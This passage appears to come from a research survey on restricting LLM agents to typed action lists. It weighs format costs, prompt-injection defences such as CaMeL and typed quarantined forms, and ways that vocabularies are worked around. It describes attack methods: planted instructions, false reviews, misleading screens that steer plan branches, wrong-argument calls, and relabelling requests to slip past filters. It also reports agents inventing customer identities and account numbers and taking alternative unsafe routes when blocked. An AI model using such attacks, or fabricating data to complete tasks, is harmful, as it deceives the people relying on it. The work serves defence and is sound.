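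### Whether strict formats weaken reasoning

A typed call might also hurt performance simply because the model has to write in a rigid format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started this debate by reporting that strict formats such as JSON lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, although they could raise it on classification, where the model only picks from a set of answers. The company dottxt replied the same year that the paper's constrained and unconstrained tests were not comparable.

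A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, and can also enforce it with constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, later tested the request alone and with enforcement, on ten models with problems in mathematics, science and logic. All six open models lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 67.1% to 61.3% when the prompt requested a format, and to 59.1% with enforcement as well. Across the open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and the request alone produced it in 36 of them. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt only requested a format.

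*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open models. The request changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points. Enforcement then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, and perhaps on the software that enforces the grammar.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier studies blamed enforcement for losses that came from unequal prompts and output formats. They also prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let P(Y\*) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y\* without constraints. Let Z_t be the probability it gives to all permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. Constrained decoding scales the probabilities of these tokens up to a total of 1, so the new probability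 is:

P_C(Y\*) = P(Y\*) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y\*). If a model would write the correct call 60% of the time and the product of the Z values is 0.9, enforcement raises this to about 67%.

The proof assumes that the model has finished the same reasoning before the constraint applies and that the format permits the correct answer. If the right action isn't on the list, its probability is zero however well the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues also tested open models with matching prompts and formats, and the models did as well or better with enforcement than without it. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 86.8% to 89.9%. The researchers accept that a model may reason worse when it has to write its reasoning in JSON.

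*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested that case on 100 hard mathematics problems. The JSON version had fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the answer. A control prompt requested the same information in ordinary prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% when it reasoned freely, 80.7% with the prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. Much of Haiku's loss came from hitting the output length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points with JSON even with four times the output limit.

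Haiku 4.5 was also one of the closed models that lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, so the long form and the output limit probably explain much of its loss here. Stronger models can also lose some accuracy. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, which is seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

One of these tests resembles a typed-call agent. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model usually wrote only the arguments, without working through the problem first. When the function was optional, the model used it for eight of the 100 problems and scored 57%. In this study and the one by Lee and colleagues, letting a model reason first and fill in the format afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. An agent that reasons before each call should therefore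 avoid most of this loss.

### Telling the three causes apart

Studies of output formats best isolate how hard the format itself is. The question stays the same, the answer field can usually hold any answer, and the model replies once, so neither a missing action nor a shortage of model calls can explain a loss. Their results suggest that capable models lose little if they can reason first. The main test by Patel and colleagues comes close to isolating the format's difficulty for whole function calls, since both versions used the same functions and the same number of model calls. The failures of three models in that test show that code can be the harder format.

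Nobody has isolated how many tasks agents fail because of extra model calls. The best evidence is the 52 robot tasks on which the typed version ran out of calls, but Si and colleagues would have to rerun them with a larger budget to find out how many it could have solved. Rai's findings complicate this, because each extra call also makes the model reread its tool list and earlier results. This extra reading could make an agent do worse even if it had plenty of calls left.

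These benchmarks are least suited to measuring the effect of what a list can't express. Rai kept only tasks that a reference program could solve with the available tools, and the E-Bench tasks come with a known database change. A request to apologise to the clinic would be left out of such a test unless the tools already included an action for it. The robot's homemade perception is the clearest example of something its typed tools could not do, but no one has counted how many of the extra successes depended on it.

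A better experiment would have one model use the same basic actions through single typed calls, plans in JSON with conditions and loops, and the same kind of plans in Python. If the JSON and Python plans allowed exactly the same operations, any difference between their results would come from the format. Running the single-call version with a small call budget and then a very large one would show how much the number of calls matters. Every version would need equally good notes on the tools, since notes and guides changed some of the results above by 20 points or more.

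To measure what the list can't express, researchers would have to start from requests that people wrote without seeing the list. Those people would also have to judge the results, because a check of the clinic's database would count the dentist request as finished once the appointment had moved.

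## How much harm typed actions prevent

Restricting an agent to a list of permitted actions may be worthwhile even if it makes the agent fail some tasks, provided the list also prevents serious harm. Researchers have mostly measured harm prevention by planting hostile text where an agent will read it and counting how often the attacker succeeds. On standard tests, the strictest designs reduce the number of successful attacks to zero. They prevent fewer of the harms that don't depend on planted instructions, and those harms may become a larger share of the total as models get better at ignoring such instructions.

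### Passing on only numbers and choices

An agent often has to act on text it can't trust. For example, it can't arrange a time with a clinic unless something reads the clinic's reply. The action-selector pattern never returns such text to the model, so it can't handle this kind of task. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a little information from the text reach the model.

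Their design uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in a short form for a privileged model, which chooses the agent's actions without seeing the text. Every field in the form must be a whole number, a decimal number, a true/false value or an enum, and lists have a maximum length. The quarantined model may still follow instructions hidden in the clinic's email, but the worst it can do is fill in the form wrongly. It can also put text in a sealed variable, which the privileged model can copy into a calendar entry but can't read.

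Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without this defence. The first shops on a simulated website with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and from 0 to 10 on its relevance. The pair of scores has 121 possible values, or about 6.9 bits, which is far too little to carry an instruction. The privileged model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page. The attacker's goal was to stop the agent from buying the right product. The researchers ran 500 shopping instructions five times each and counted an instruction as completed if the agent got it fully right in three of the five trials.

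The second agent arranges meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model passes on only the time slots the other person suggests. The attacks try to get private details from the user's calendar.

The third agent fixes 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems in Python projects. The quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on the type of bug, chosen from a list of about 50, along with file and line numbers. A planning model that has never seen the report writes three plans for a fix. A judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan. The attacks tried to make the agent add a file nobody had asked for.

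| Agent | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Attack success rate, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are only three shopping instructions and one meeting, so the defence barely changed utility there. The shopping agent failed nearly four in five instructions anyway, so it is a weak test of how much the defence reduces utility. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful fixes. Jacob and colleagues think this is because the repair depends heavily on the ordinary language in a bug report. A category and a line number show where a bug is, but not what the person who reported it expected the program to do.

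The defence therefore seems to have few drawbacks when a few typed fields can hold everything the task needs. If the clinic answers "Tuesday at ten, but at our other branch", the sealed variable could carry the branch into the calendar, but the privileged model still couldn't check whether the patient can get from there to Maya's recital. Someone also has to design the form, and the one for bug reports took considerable testing.

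### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets free text through but controls where it can go. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a program for the whole task. For "Send Ana a summary of the meeting notes", the program might be:

```python
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
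send_email("ana@example.com", summary)
```

The quarantined model writes the summary but has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value depends on (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). It checks these records against security policies before every tool call. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. Since `summary` depends on `notes`, the interpreter would then stop the email if Ana weren't authorised to read the notes.

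As in the plan-then-execute pattern, hidden text in the notes can distort the summary but can't add a second email.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, Slack and travel services, and 35 attacker goals. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, Suprep AI Labs, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security in the original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

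In later tests, CaMeL reduced task completion much more. In *AgentSys* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 29 of 97 tasks. Each paper presents a rival system that completed about twice as many tasks, and the rival's designers had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. The choice of model probably matters too. So does documentation of what each tool returns, as Rai found with code actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

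They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when one agent hands parts of a job to others. Even if CaMeL protects every agent separately, text that one agent handles as data can reach the next as part of its instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo for several agents:

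| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

About 94% of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, because attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in large tests. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may only mean that it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task, since it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks.

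CaMeL still reduced utility with better models. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered agents' success rates by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Someone running a current model would therefore lose roughly 14 points of utility to remove an attack rate that was 1.5% or less in this test. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that books appointments.

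Less strict defences reduce utility much less. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 28–47% to 1–3% across three models, while utility changed by less than three points. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), choosing a short list of tools for each task was enough to cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% with no loss of utility. Reducing attack success from a few percent to zero seems to stop agents from completing far more tasks than reducing it from 40% to a few percent.

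### False values of the right type

The zeros that Jacob and colleagues report exclude false reviews. A glowing review of a bad product gets a support score of 9 or 10, which is a valid number and an accurate summary of the review. Taking the median score limits the damage. If a product has nine reviews, an attacker needs to write five of them to control the result. The median gives no protection when a product has only one review, which is a good reason to show the privileged model how many reviews there are. Jacob and colleagues treat this deception as separate from prompt injection because it doesn't change the agent's task, but the buyer still ends up with the bad product.

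A false yes or no can do more damage, because a program may branch on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for every situation it expects, such as a visible cookie banner. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. While the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and the system turns its report into a yes or no. Misleading content on a web page can produce the wrong answer and send the agent down a branch meant for other circumstances. The privileged model wrote every step in that branch, so CaMeL has no grounds to block it.

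The action types are also much less informative when an agent operates a screen. A call such as `click(x, y)` specifies only a position, and depending on what is there, it might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site. A policy can't usefully forbid clicking the way it can forbid `send_email` to strangers. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the model's answers with the page's underlying code and checking whether a second model agreed, but concluded that any such defence can work only some of the time. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

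### Permitted actions with the wrong argument

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much depends on the arguments. They wrote 200 attacks on an agent with four tools, for sending email, creating calendar events, writing files and querying a database. In each attack the agent uses the right tool but one argument is wrong, such as the recipient. They replayed the resulting calls through several checks, along with 200 harmless versions of the same tasks:

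| Check | Attacks let through, of 200 |
|---|---|
| The tool is on the list | 200 |
| The tool matches what the user asked for | 200 |
| Each argument comes from a permitted source | 101 |
| Simplified version of CaMeL's check | 74 |
| IntentFlow | 24 |

All five checks let every harmless task through. The results in the first two rows follow from the test's design, since every attack uses a permitted and appropriate tool. They still show that a list of action types gives no protection once an attacker controls an argument. IntentFlow, the system Ameur and colleagues propose, also compares arguments such as recipients and file paths with a record of what the user authorised. All 24 attacks that got past it changed the content of a message, event or file, in fields that must accept outside text to be useful.

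Another test used 50 cases in which the wrong value came from a trusted source. For example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. This can happen without an attacker. The check on sources allowed all 50 because the sources were trusted. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and completed 50 similar harmless tasks. The simplified CaMeL check also blocked all 50, but it refused 16 of the harmless tasks because it required the exact address to appear in the request.

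These results are close to a best case for IntentFlow. The researchers gave it a correct record of what each user wanted and told it which documents contained attacks. They also assumed in the replay that the attack had already fooled the model. When they let one model write its own calls, it proposed only 17 corrupted calls in 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked them all.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that gives each argument of a tool call a role. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. With the three strongest of the five models tested on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. Assigning the roles is harder than enforcing them. On 20 real tools, PACT's software identified 87.1% of argument roles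 correctly and traced 77.4% of values to the right source.

An approved recipient doesn't make the content safe either. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service, and they planted an instruction to include a secret. Cutting off the network prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When the researchers allowed uploads to the approved service, both the reports and the secrets got through. In a later experiment they accepted only uploads with exactly the approved content. This stopped the attacks but also rejected harmless reports with different formatting, until they changed the check to ignore such differences. That experiment had only 16 runs, but it suggests that a designer can prevent these leaks when the permitted content is known in advance, which it isn't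 for the apology to the clinic.

### Harmful combinations and harmful requests

Attackers can also combine harmless calls into a harmful sequence, like the program that cancelled every appointment in a calendar. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of attacks built this way. Each prompt looked almost harmless on its own, but the sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The strongest defence in the study reduced that success rate by only 28.8%.

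In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a simple rule for one common form of the problem, in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company. Every value has a set of places it may go, and a value made from several others may go only where all of them may. If B(v) is that set for a value v, then:

B(combined) = B(v₁) ∩ B(v₂) ∩ … ∩ B(vₙ)

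A summary that combines a confidential document with a public web page can therefore go only where the confidential document can. The rule covers data that moves through the system's own tools, but not harmful sequences of actions that leak no data, such as the cancellations. To prevent those, a designer needs rules about the sequence itself, like Agent-C's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds such rules to CaMeL and checks the program against them before it runs.

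None of this helps much when the user wants something harmful. Jacob and colleagues' system and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted, so the privileged model will plan a harmful task unless it refuses on its own. A short list of permitted actions still limits what such a user can do. Someone with access to the clinic's agent could try to cancel a stranger's appointment, but couldn't use the agent to empty a bank account. To prevent the cancellation, the clinic needs a rule about who owns the appointment, like Agent-C's rule about orders.

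### Blocked actions and safe tasks

When a check blocks an agent's action, the agent still has to finish the task some other way. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the share of unsafe actions that a system blocks from the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and within the rules. They conclude that no existing system reliably turns success at blocking unsafe actions into success at completing tasks this way.

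Their main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models as airline and retail customer service agents in 2,970 simulated conversations. In some versions, a verifier, also a language model, could reject each proposed action up to three times. In the retail tasks, it caught 94.1% of one model's rule-breaking proposals. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. The extra checking and planning also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens used.

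Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. The figures support this only partly. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of airline tasks and 21.2% of retail tasks, and it broke a rule in every task it completed, so it had no safe successes that a verifier could have turned into failures. With a verifier, the other model, GLM-4-9B, safely completed about 5% of airline tasks, up from 0.7%.

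In most of the violations, the model made up information, often inventing a name or an account number instead of asking the customer for identification. In some cases the shop's system accepted it. An invented account number in the right format passes any type check. Sah and colleagues suggest accepting an identifier only if it has already appeared in the conversation or in a tool's result, a condition that ordinary software could check.

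The size of the gap is very uncertain. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for it "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, because it rests on one study of one type of task with no confidence intervals. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their survey. Agent-C, by contrast, raised the share of similar tasks that agents completed within the rules. It checked actions with exact rules instead of a language model's judgement, and most of the models it was tested with were stronger. This suggests that the gap depends a good deal on the checker and the model.

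### Mistakes without an attacker

As newer models obey fewer planted instructions, the case for typed actions depends more on the mistakes those models make on their own. Typed actions clearly prevent one kind, invalid tool calls. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts designed to make them invent tools or arguments. When the models wrote their calls as unrestricted JSON, 13% to 57% of attempts produced an invalid call, depending on the model, and 34 calls named a tool that didn't exist. When the models' tool interface enforced a schema, only three calls did. Checking calls against the list of tools rejected all 322 invalid calls from both conditions, but this was guaranteed because Iyer used the same list to decide which calls were invalid. The check can't catch a call whose arguments were meant for another tool but happen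 to fit the tool it names.

Errors of meaning are harder to catch than errors of form. *Gecko* (2026) describes a validator that found every error of form. It used a language model to check for values that had the right type but didn't suit the tool, such as a company's name instead of its stock ticker, and found only 60% to 70% of them. Errors of meaning also seem more important. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), when an agent misuses a tool for a harmless purpose, the most common failure is a wrong argument, such as the wrong recipient or bank account.

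An action can be harmful even when every argument is what the user asked for. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that can be noticed only by combining two harmless facts. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a prawn curry for a lunch guest, and an earlier email mentions the guest's shellfish allergy. A person would probably notice the problem, but a check on the order would not catch it, because the order is valid, permitted and exactly what the user requested.

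Nobody has measured how many such mistakes a fixed list prevents in ordinary use. For coding agents, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) keeps each task's original test of correctness and adds a test for harm, so a run can count as both successful and harmful. Researchers could do the same with ordinary requests for email, calendars and payments. They would give one current model the same requests under several conditions: unrestricted code, typed calls, typed calls with checks on the arguments, and all of these with rules about sequences. They would record how many tasks the model finished, how many did harm, and how serious and reversible the harm was.

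They should also sort the harmful runs by what could have stopped them. If most involve invented tools or malformed arguments, a schema is enough. If most involve the wrong recipient or amount, comparing arguments with the user's request is the useful protection, and the number of permitted intents hardly matters. If most resemble the lunch order, better models or human review would help more than a schema or a comparison of arguments.

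Such a study would have to be large, because serious mistakes are presumably rare. Researchers would need about 4,700 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful runs from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks.

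## How people work around the list

A list of actions prevents harm only while each entry keeps the meaning its designers gave it. If a clinic's staff start using `confirm` to mean "this patient rang about something", a rule about confirmations no longer protects anyone. Labels in the agent languages of the 1990s lost their meaning in much the same way, and something similar can happen today when developers give an agent a tool that runs any command.

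### Why so many messages became "tell"

KQML had many performatives, including several for asking questions. According to Singh (2018), in *Communication Theory*, developers mostly used just one of them, `tell`, and put everything else the receiver needed to know into the body of the message, in whatever way suited them. A patient's agent might have asked for a new appointment like this:

```
(tell
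  :sender    patient-agent
  :receiver  clinic-agent
  :content   "todo(move, dentist-thu, next-week)")
```

The message is valid KQML, and the clinic's agent will understand it if its programmers know that `todo` marks a request. Another company might write `wants(patient, move(dentist-thu))` for the same purpose. Both companies use KQML, but their agents can't read each other's requests. Singh adds that developers left these extra layers of meaning undocumented, so an outsider would have had to read the code. Labrou and Finin, who worked on KQML, refer to its "many dialects and variants".

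The list already had ways to ask, so its length can't be the only reason developers did this. Singh's explanation is that KQML gave them no basis for choosing among the message types. The choice also often made little difference, because the receiver's own code determined what happened to the content. FIPA defined its message types precisely, but Chopra and colleagues point out that JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered them without implementing their semantics. A programmer who labelled a request as `inform` would have seen no error for breaking FIPA's definition.

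Singh gives no counts and favours a rival approach, so it is hard to know how large a share he meant by "mostly". Labrou and Finin, who had less reason to exaggerate KQML's problems, confirm that it had dialects but do not confirm that `tell` was overused.

Function calling is less exposed to this problem because the label selects the code that runs. When a developer calls `cancel`, it cancels an appointment, whatever the developer intended. A label's meaning can drift much further when the action accepts free text or runs whatever program it receives.

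### How a request can become an "inform"

Arcol, the language on which FIPA based its own, defined messages by what agents believe and intend. This made some labels almost interchangeable. Suppose the patient's agent i wants the clinic's agent j to perform an action a, such as moving the appointment. It can send a `request`, or it can send:

⟨i, inform(j, I_i Done(a))⟩

Here I_i means "i intends that" and Done(a) means that someone has carried out a. In this message, the patient's agent tells the clinic that it intends the appointment to be moved. Arcol was designed for sincere agents that helped each other, so the clinic's agent would believe the message and move the appointment, as it would after a `request`.

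FIPA used the same device in its standard. It defined `accept-proposal` as an `inform` that the sender intends the receiver to perform an action once some condition holds. It also explained under `cancel` that a request has the effect of informing the receiver of the sender's intention. FIPA kept `request` as a separate primitive act, but a cooperative receiver could act on an `inform` of that intention instead.

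Replacing a `request` with an `inform` can get a message past software that checks only the labels. A clinic might accept an `inform` from anyone but a `request` only from registered patients. A stranger's agent could then send an `inform` saying that it wants an appointment moved, and the filter would let it through. If the clinic's agent acts on whatever it learns others want, it will move the appointment as if it had accepted a `request`.

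Singh's definitions in terms of commitments prevent this, because an `inform` then binds only its sender and doesn't oblige the clinic to move anything.

### What 22 labels can carry

Even when everyone uses the labels correctly, a label can convey only a little of what a message says. Let M be a whole message, L its label and H the average amount of information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Since the message includes its label:

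H(M) = H(L) + H(M | L)

The last term is the information that remains once the receiver knows the label. With n labels, H(L) is at most log₂ n, and it reaches that maximum only if senders use all the labels equally often. For FIPA's 22 acts, the maximum is log₂ 22, or about 4.5 bits.

Choosing one of the 8,000 rescheduling calls in the clinic example takes about 13 bits if all are equally likely. A label with 22 possible values supplies at most about 4.5 bits, so at least 8.5 must come from elsewhere. In the clinic example they come from the typed arguments, which software can check. An apology or a half-formed preference has no typed argument. If it goes into the message at all, it goes into a free-text field, where the schema checks only that the value is a string.

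Labels usually carry less information than the maximum possible. If 90% of messages have the same label and the other 21 labels share the rest equally, the label carries only about 0.9 bits. Lengthening the list by itself helps very little, because doubling the number of labels adds at most one bit. A new label is useful mainly when it comes with typed arguments for details that people used to write as free text.

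The same limit makes Jacob and colleagues' typed forms safe for their privileged model to read. They cap the length of lists because an attacker could otherwise encode text in a long series of permitted values. Typed fields can carry free text in the same way if a message may contain any number of them.

### One action that accepts any command

Some coding agents have almost no vocabulary of actions. mini-SWE-agent, an open-source program for repairing software, has one action, which runs a command in the bash shell. Because the action's label is always the same, it carries zero bits of information (log₂ 1). For a specific task such as opening a pull request (a proposed change to a project), the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* recommends telling the model to work it out instead of programming a new action. SWE-bench, which publishes rankings of models on software repairs, uses this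 minimal setup to compare the models fairly.

A database tool can be just as broad. A clinic might let its agent make these calls:

```
run_query("SELECT start FROM appointments WHERE id = 'dentist-thu'")
run_query("DELETE FROM appointments")
```

An agent can use the same tool to look up the time of an appointment or to delete every appointment a clinic has. Both calls are valid, and a check on the tool's name would treat them alike.

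Researchers who want to know what a shell agent did have to create a vocabulary for its actions afterwards. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) sorts mini-SWE-agent's commands into reading, searching, editing and testing, with a "misc" category for the rest. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) breaks down 153,496 commands that agents used to act on a computer. Writing files made up 33.7%, version control with git 11.6% and deleting files 3.0%. About a quarter of the commands ran a script in Python, JavaScript or bash, and the names of those commands didn't show what the agent had done.

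A designer can also put types back inside the free-text field. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode parses every shell command before running it. If a user chooses "always allow" for a commit, the permission covers `git commit *`, not every git command. To decide how many words of a command the permission should include, OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries that a language model wrote. The dictionary is in effect another fixed vocabulary. It suits git, where the second word of a command names an action, but a permission to run Python scripts would put little limit on what the scripts may do.

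### How often agents use general tools

The best public record of what deployed coding agents do comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agents made about two million tool calls:

| Type of call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Shell commands, including git | 46.0% |
| Reading, editing and writing files | 31.0% |
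| Searching text, partly through the shell | 7.7% |
| Tools the user had added through MCP | 1.4% |
| Questions to the user | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 13.5% |

These agents had specialised tools, but they used the shell more than any of those tools. Not all of the shell calls, which made up 46% of the total, were workarounds, since git is normally run in a shell. Programmers also need a shell more than most people do. The sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software.

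The nearest evidence for agents in general is the count of public MCP tools in *How are AI agents used?*, which grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Only about 14% of the tools were general-purpose, such as those that control a browser or run code, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over 16 months. Downloads measure installations, not calls, and human experts agreed with the study's automatic sorting into narrow and general tools only 72% of the time.

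Tools have also become much easier to write. The share of new MCP servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% between January 2025 and February 2026. Anyone can publish a tool, so the growing collection of tools resembles KQML's dialects more than a single shared list.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested why agents might prefer a shell. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two sets of office tasks, one in a simulated software company and the other in banking, consulting and law. The first set came with 60 typed tools and the second with 20. The table shows how much each alternative changed the average score compared with typed tools alone:

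| What the agent could use | Software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | +24.6 points | +6.2 points |
| Shell and typed tools | +24.1 points | +5.9 points |
| Programs that could call only the typed tools | +3.5 points | −1.5 points |

Most of the shell's advantage disappeared when agents could write programs but could use only the listed tools. This suggests that the tools lacked something the agents needed, and that combining them in code couldn't supply it. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, because models learn to use bash in training, and only 65% of the restricted programs in the software company ran successfully.

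In another version, the agents had a shell and no list of tools, and Mak and colleagues encouraged them to save scripts for later tasks. The agents rebuilt much of the designers' list: of the 30 most used scripts, 23 did roughly the same job as one of the typed tools. For example, agents wrote a script for the company's file-sharing service and used it in 122 runs. But the two most popular scripts for the banking, consulting and law tasks, which extracted text and searched office documents, had no direct counterpart among the typed tools. Agents used them in 254 and 133 runs.

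Agents can rely less on the shell when they have good specialised tools. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that one agent, MASAI, used bash almost only to run Python files, probably because it had its own tools for common commands such as listing a folder. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reports that coding agents used some of their specialised tools very often, but called one for tracking hypotheses fewer than five times in most runs. They also tended to return to bash to run tests. The work still done in the shell may be the hardest to check.

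### Reviewed additions

The most obvious remedy is to add missing intents to the list after a review. FIPA maintained a public list of approved and proposed acts. Each new act needed a definition and a unique name, which had to be an English word or abbreviation that suggested its meaning. This keeps the labels consistent and lets developers look up their meanings.

Review takes time, and people won't always wait for it. FIPA's standard dates from 2002, and *The Design of Communicative Act Libraries* (2010) was still proposing a systematic way to add acts because the generic ones weren't expressive enough for specific applications. In the meantime, a developer who needed an act for giving advice could use `inform`. Once other programs depend on that use of `inform`, it may be too late to replace it with a better label.

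Every addition also makes the list longer for everyone, and models choose less accurately from long lists. Reviewers may be tempted to approve one broad entry, such as the "custom script" intent in Koutidis and colleagues' security system, instead of ten narrow ones. This ends the complaints but brings back the original problem.

Reviewers could use the workarounds to decide what to add to the list. A script that agents wrote for themselves and used in 254 runs is a strong candidate. Its author would still have to give it typed arguments, because saving an unrestricted script under a new name adds no protection.

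### An "other" type that goes to a person

A designer can instead add a type called `other` for messages that no software acts on. A staff member reads each one and decides what to do. Users then have less reason to misuse `confirm`, so the remaining types are more likely to keep their meaning.

Messages marked `other` take up staff time. Suppose a clinic gets 500 messages a day and each one marked `other` takes three minutes to handle. If 5% of messages are marked that way, staff spend 75 minutes a day on them. At 30%, they spend seven and a half hours.

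Baumann and colleagues sorted developers' prompts into seven specific intents, such as debugging and testing, but 31.5% ended up under "other". Their classifier saw each prompt without the rest of the conversation, so some of the prompts under "other" were probably requests that were clear in context. A person reading the whole exchange would use "other" less often.

The speed of the reply also affects how people use the list. If `other` takes until the next day and `confirm` works at once, some users will submit their request as `confirm` even if it doesn't fit. If staff answer `other` quickly and well, people may stop using the specific types, much as a group could send everything as "Free-form" in The Coordinator.

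Agents in the SWE-chat logs asked their users only about one question for every 230 tool calls. Makers of coding agents also seem to be moving away from asking about every step. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions now default to "auto mode" on every plan, though users can still choose manual mode. This suggests that many developers find constant approval too much trouble, even though they are well placed to judge the commands. A clinic's receptionist would probably have less patience for approving each step.

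### A list of what is forbidden

In the 2011 collection by Chopra and colleagues, Bentahar proposes listing only what agents may not do and leaving them free to do anything else. An agent would then not need to disguise an unusual but harmless request as a `tell`.

Bentahar acknowledged that such flexibility would probably take more computation, and that nobody had a way to measure flexibility and balance it against computation. Another contributor, Yolum, said that rules that leave agents very free don't list everything that is acceptable, which makes it harder to verify that an agent has complied.

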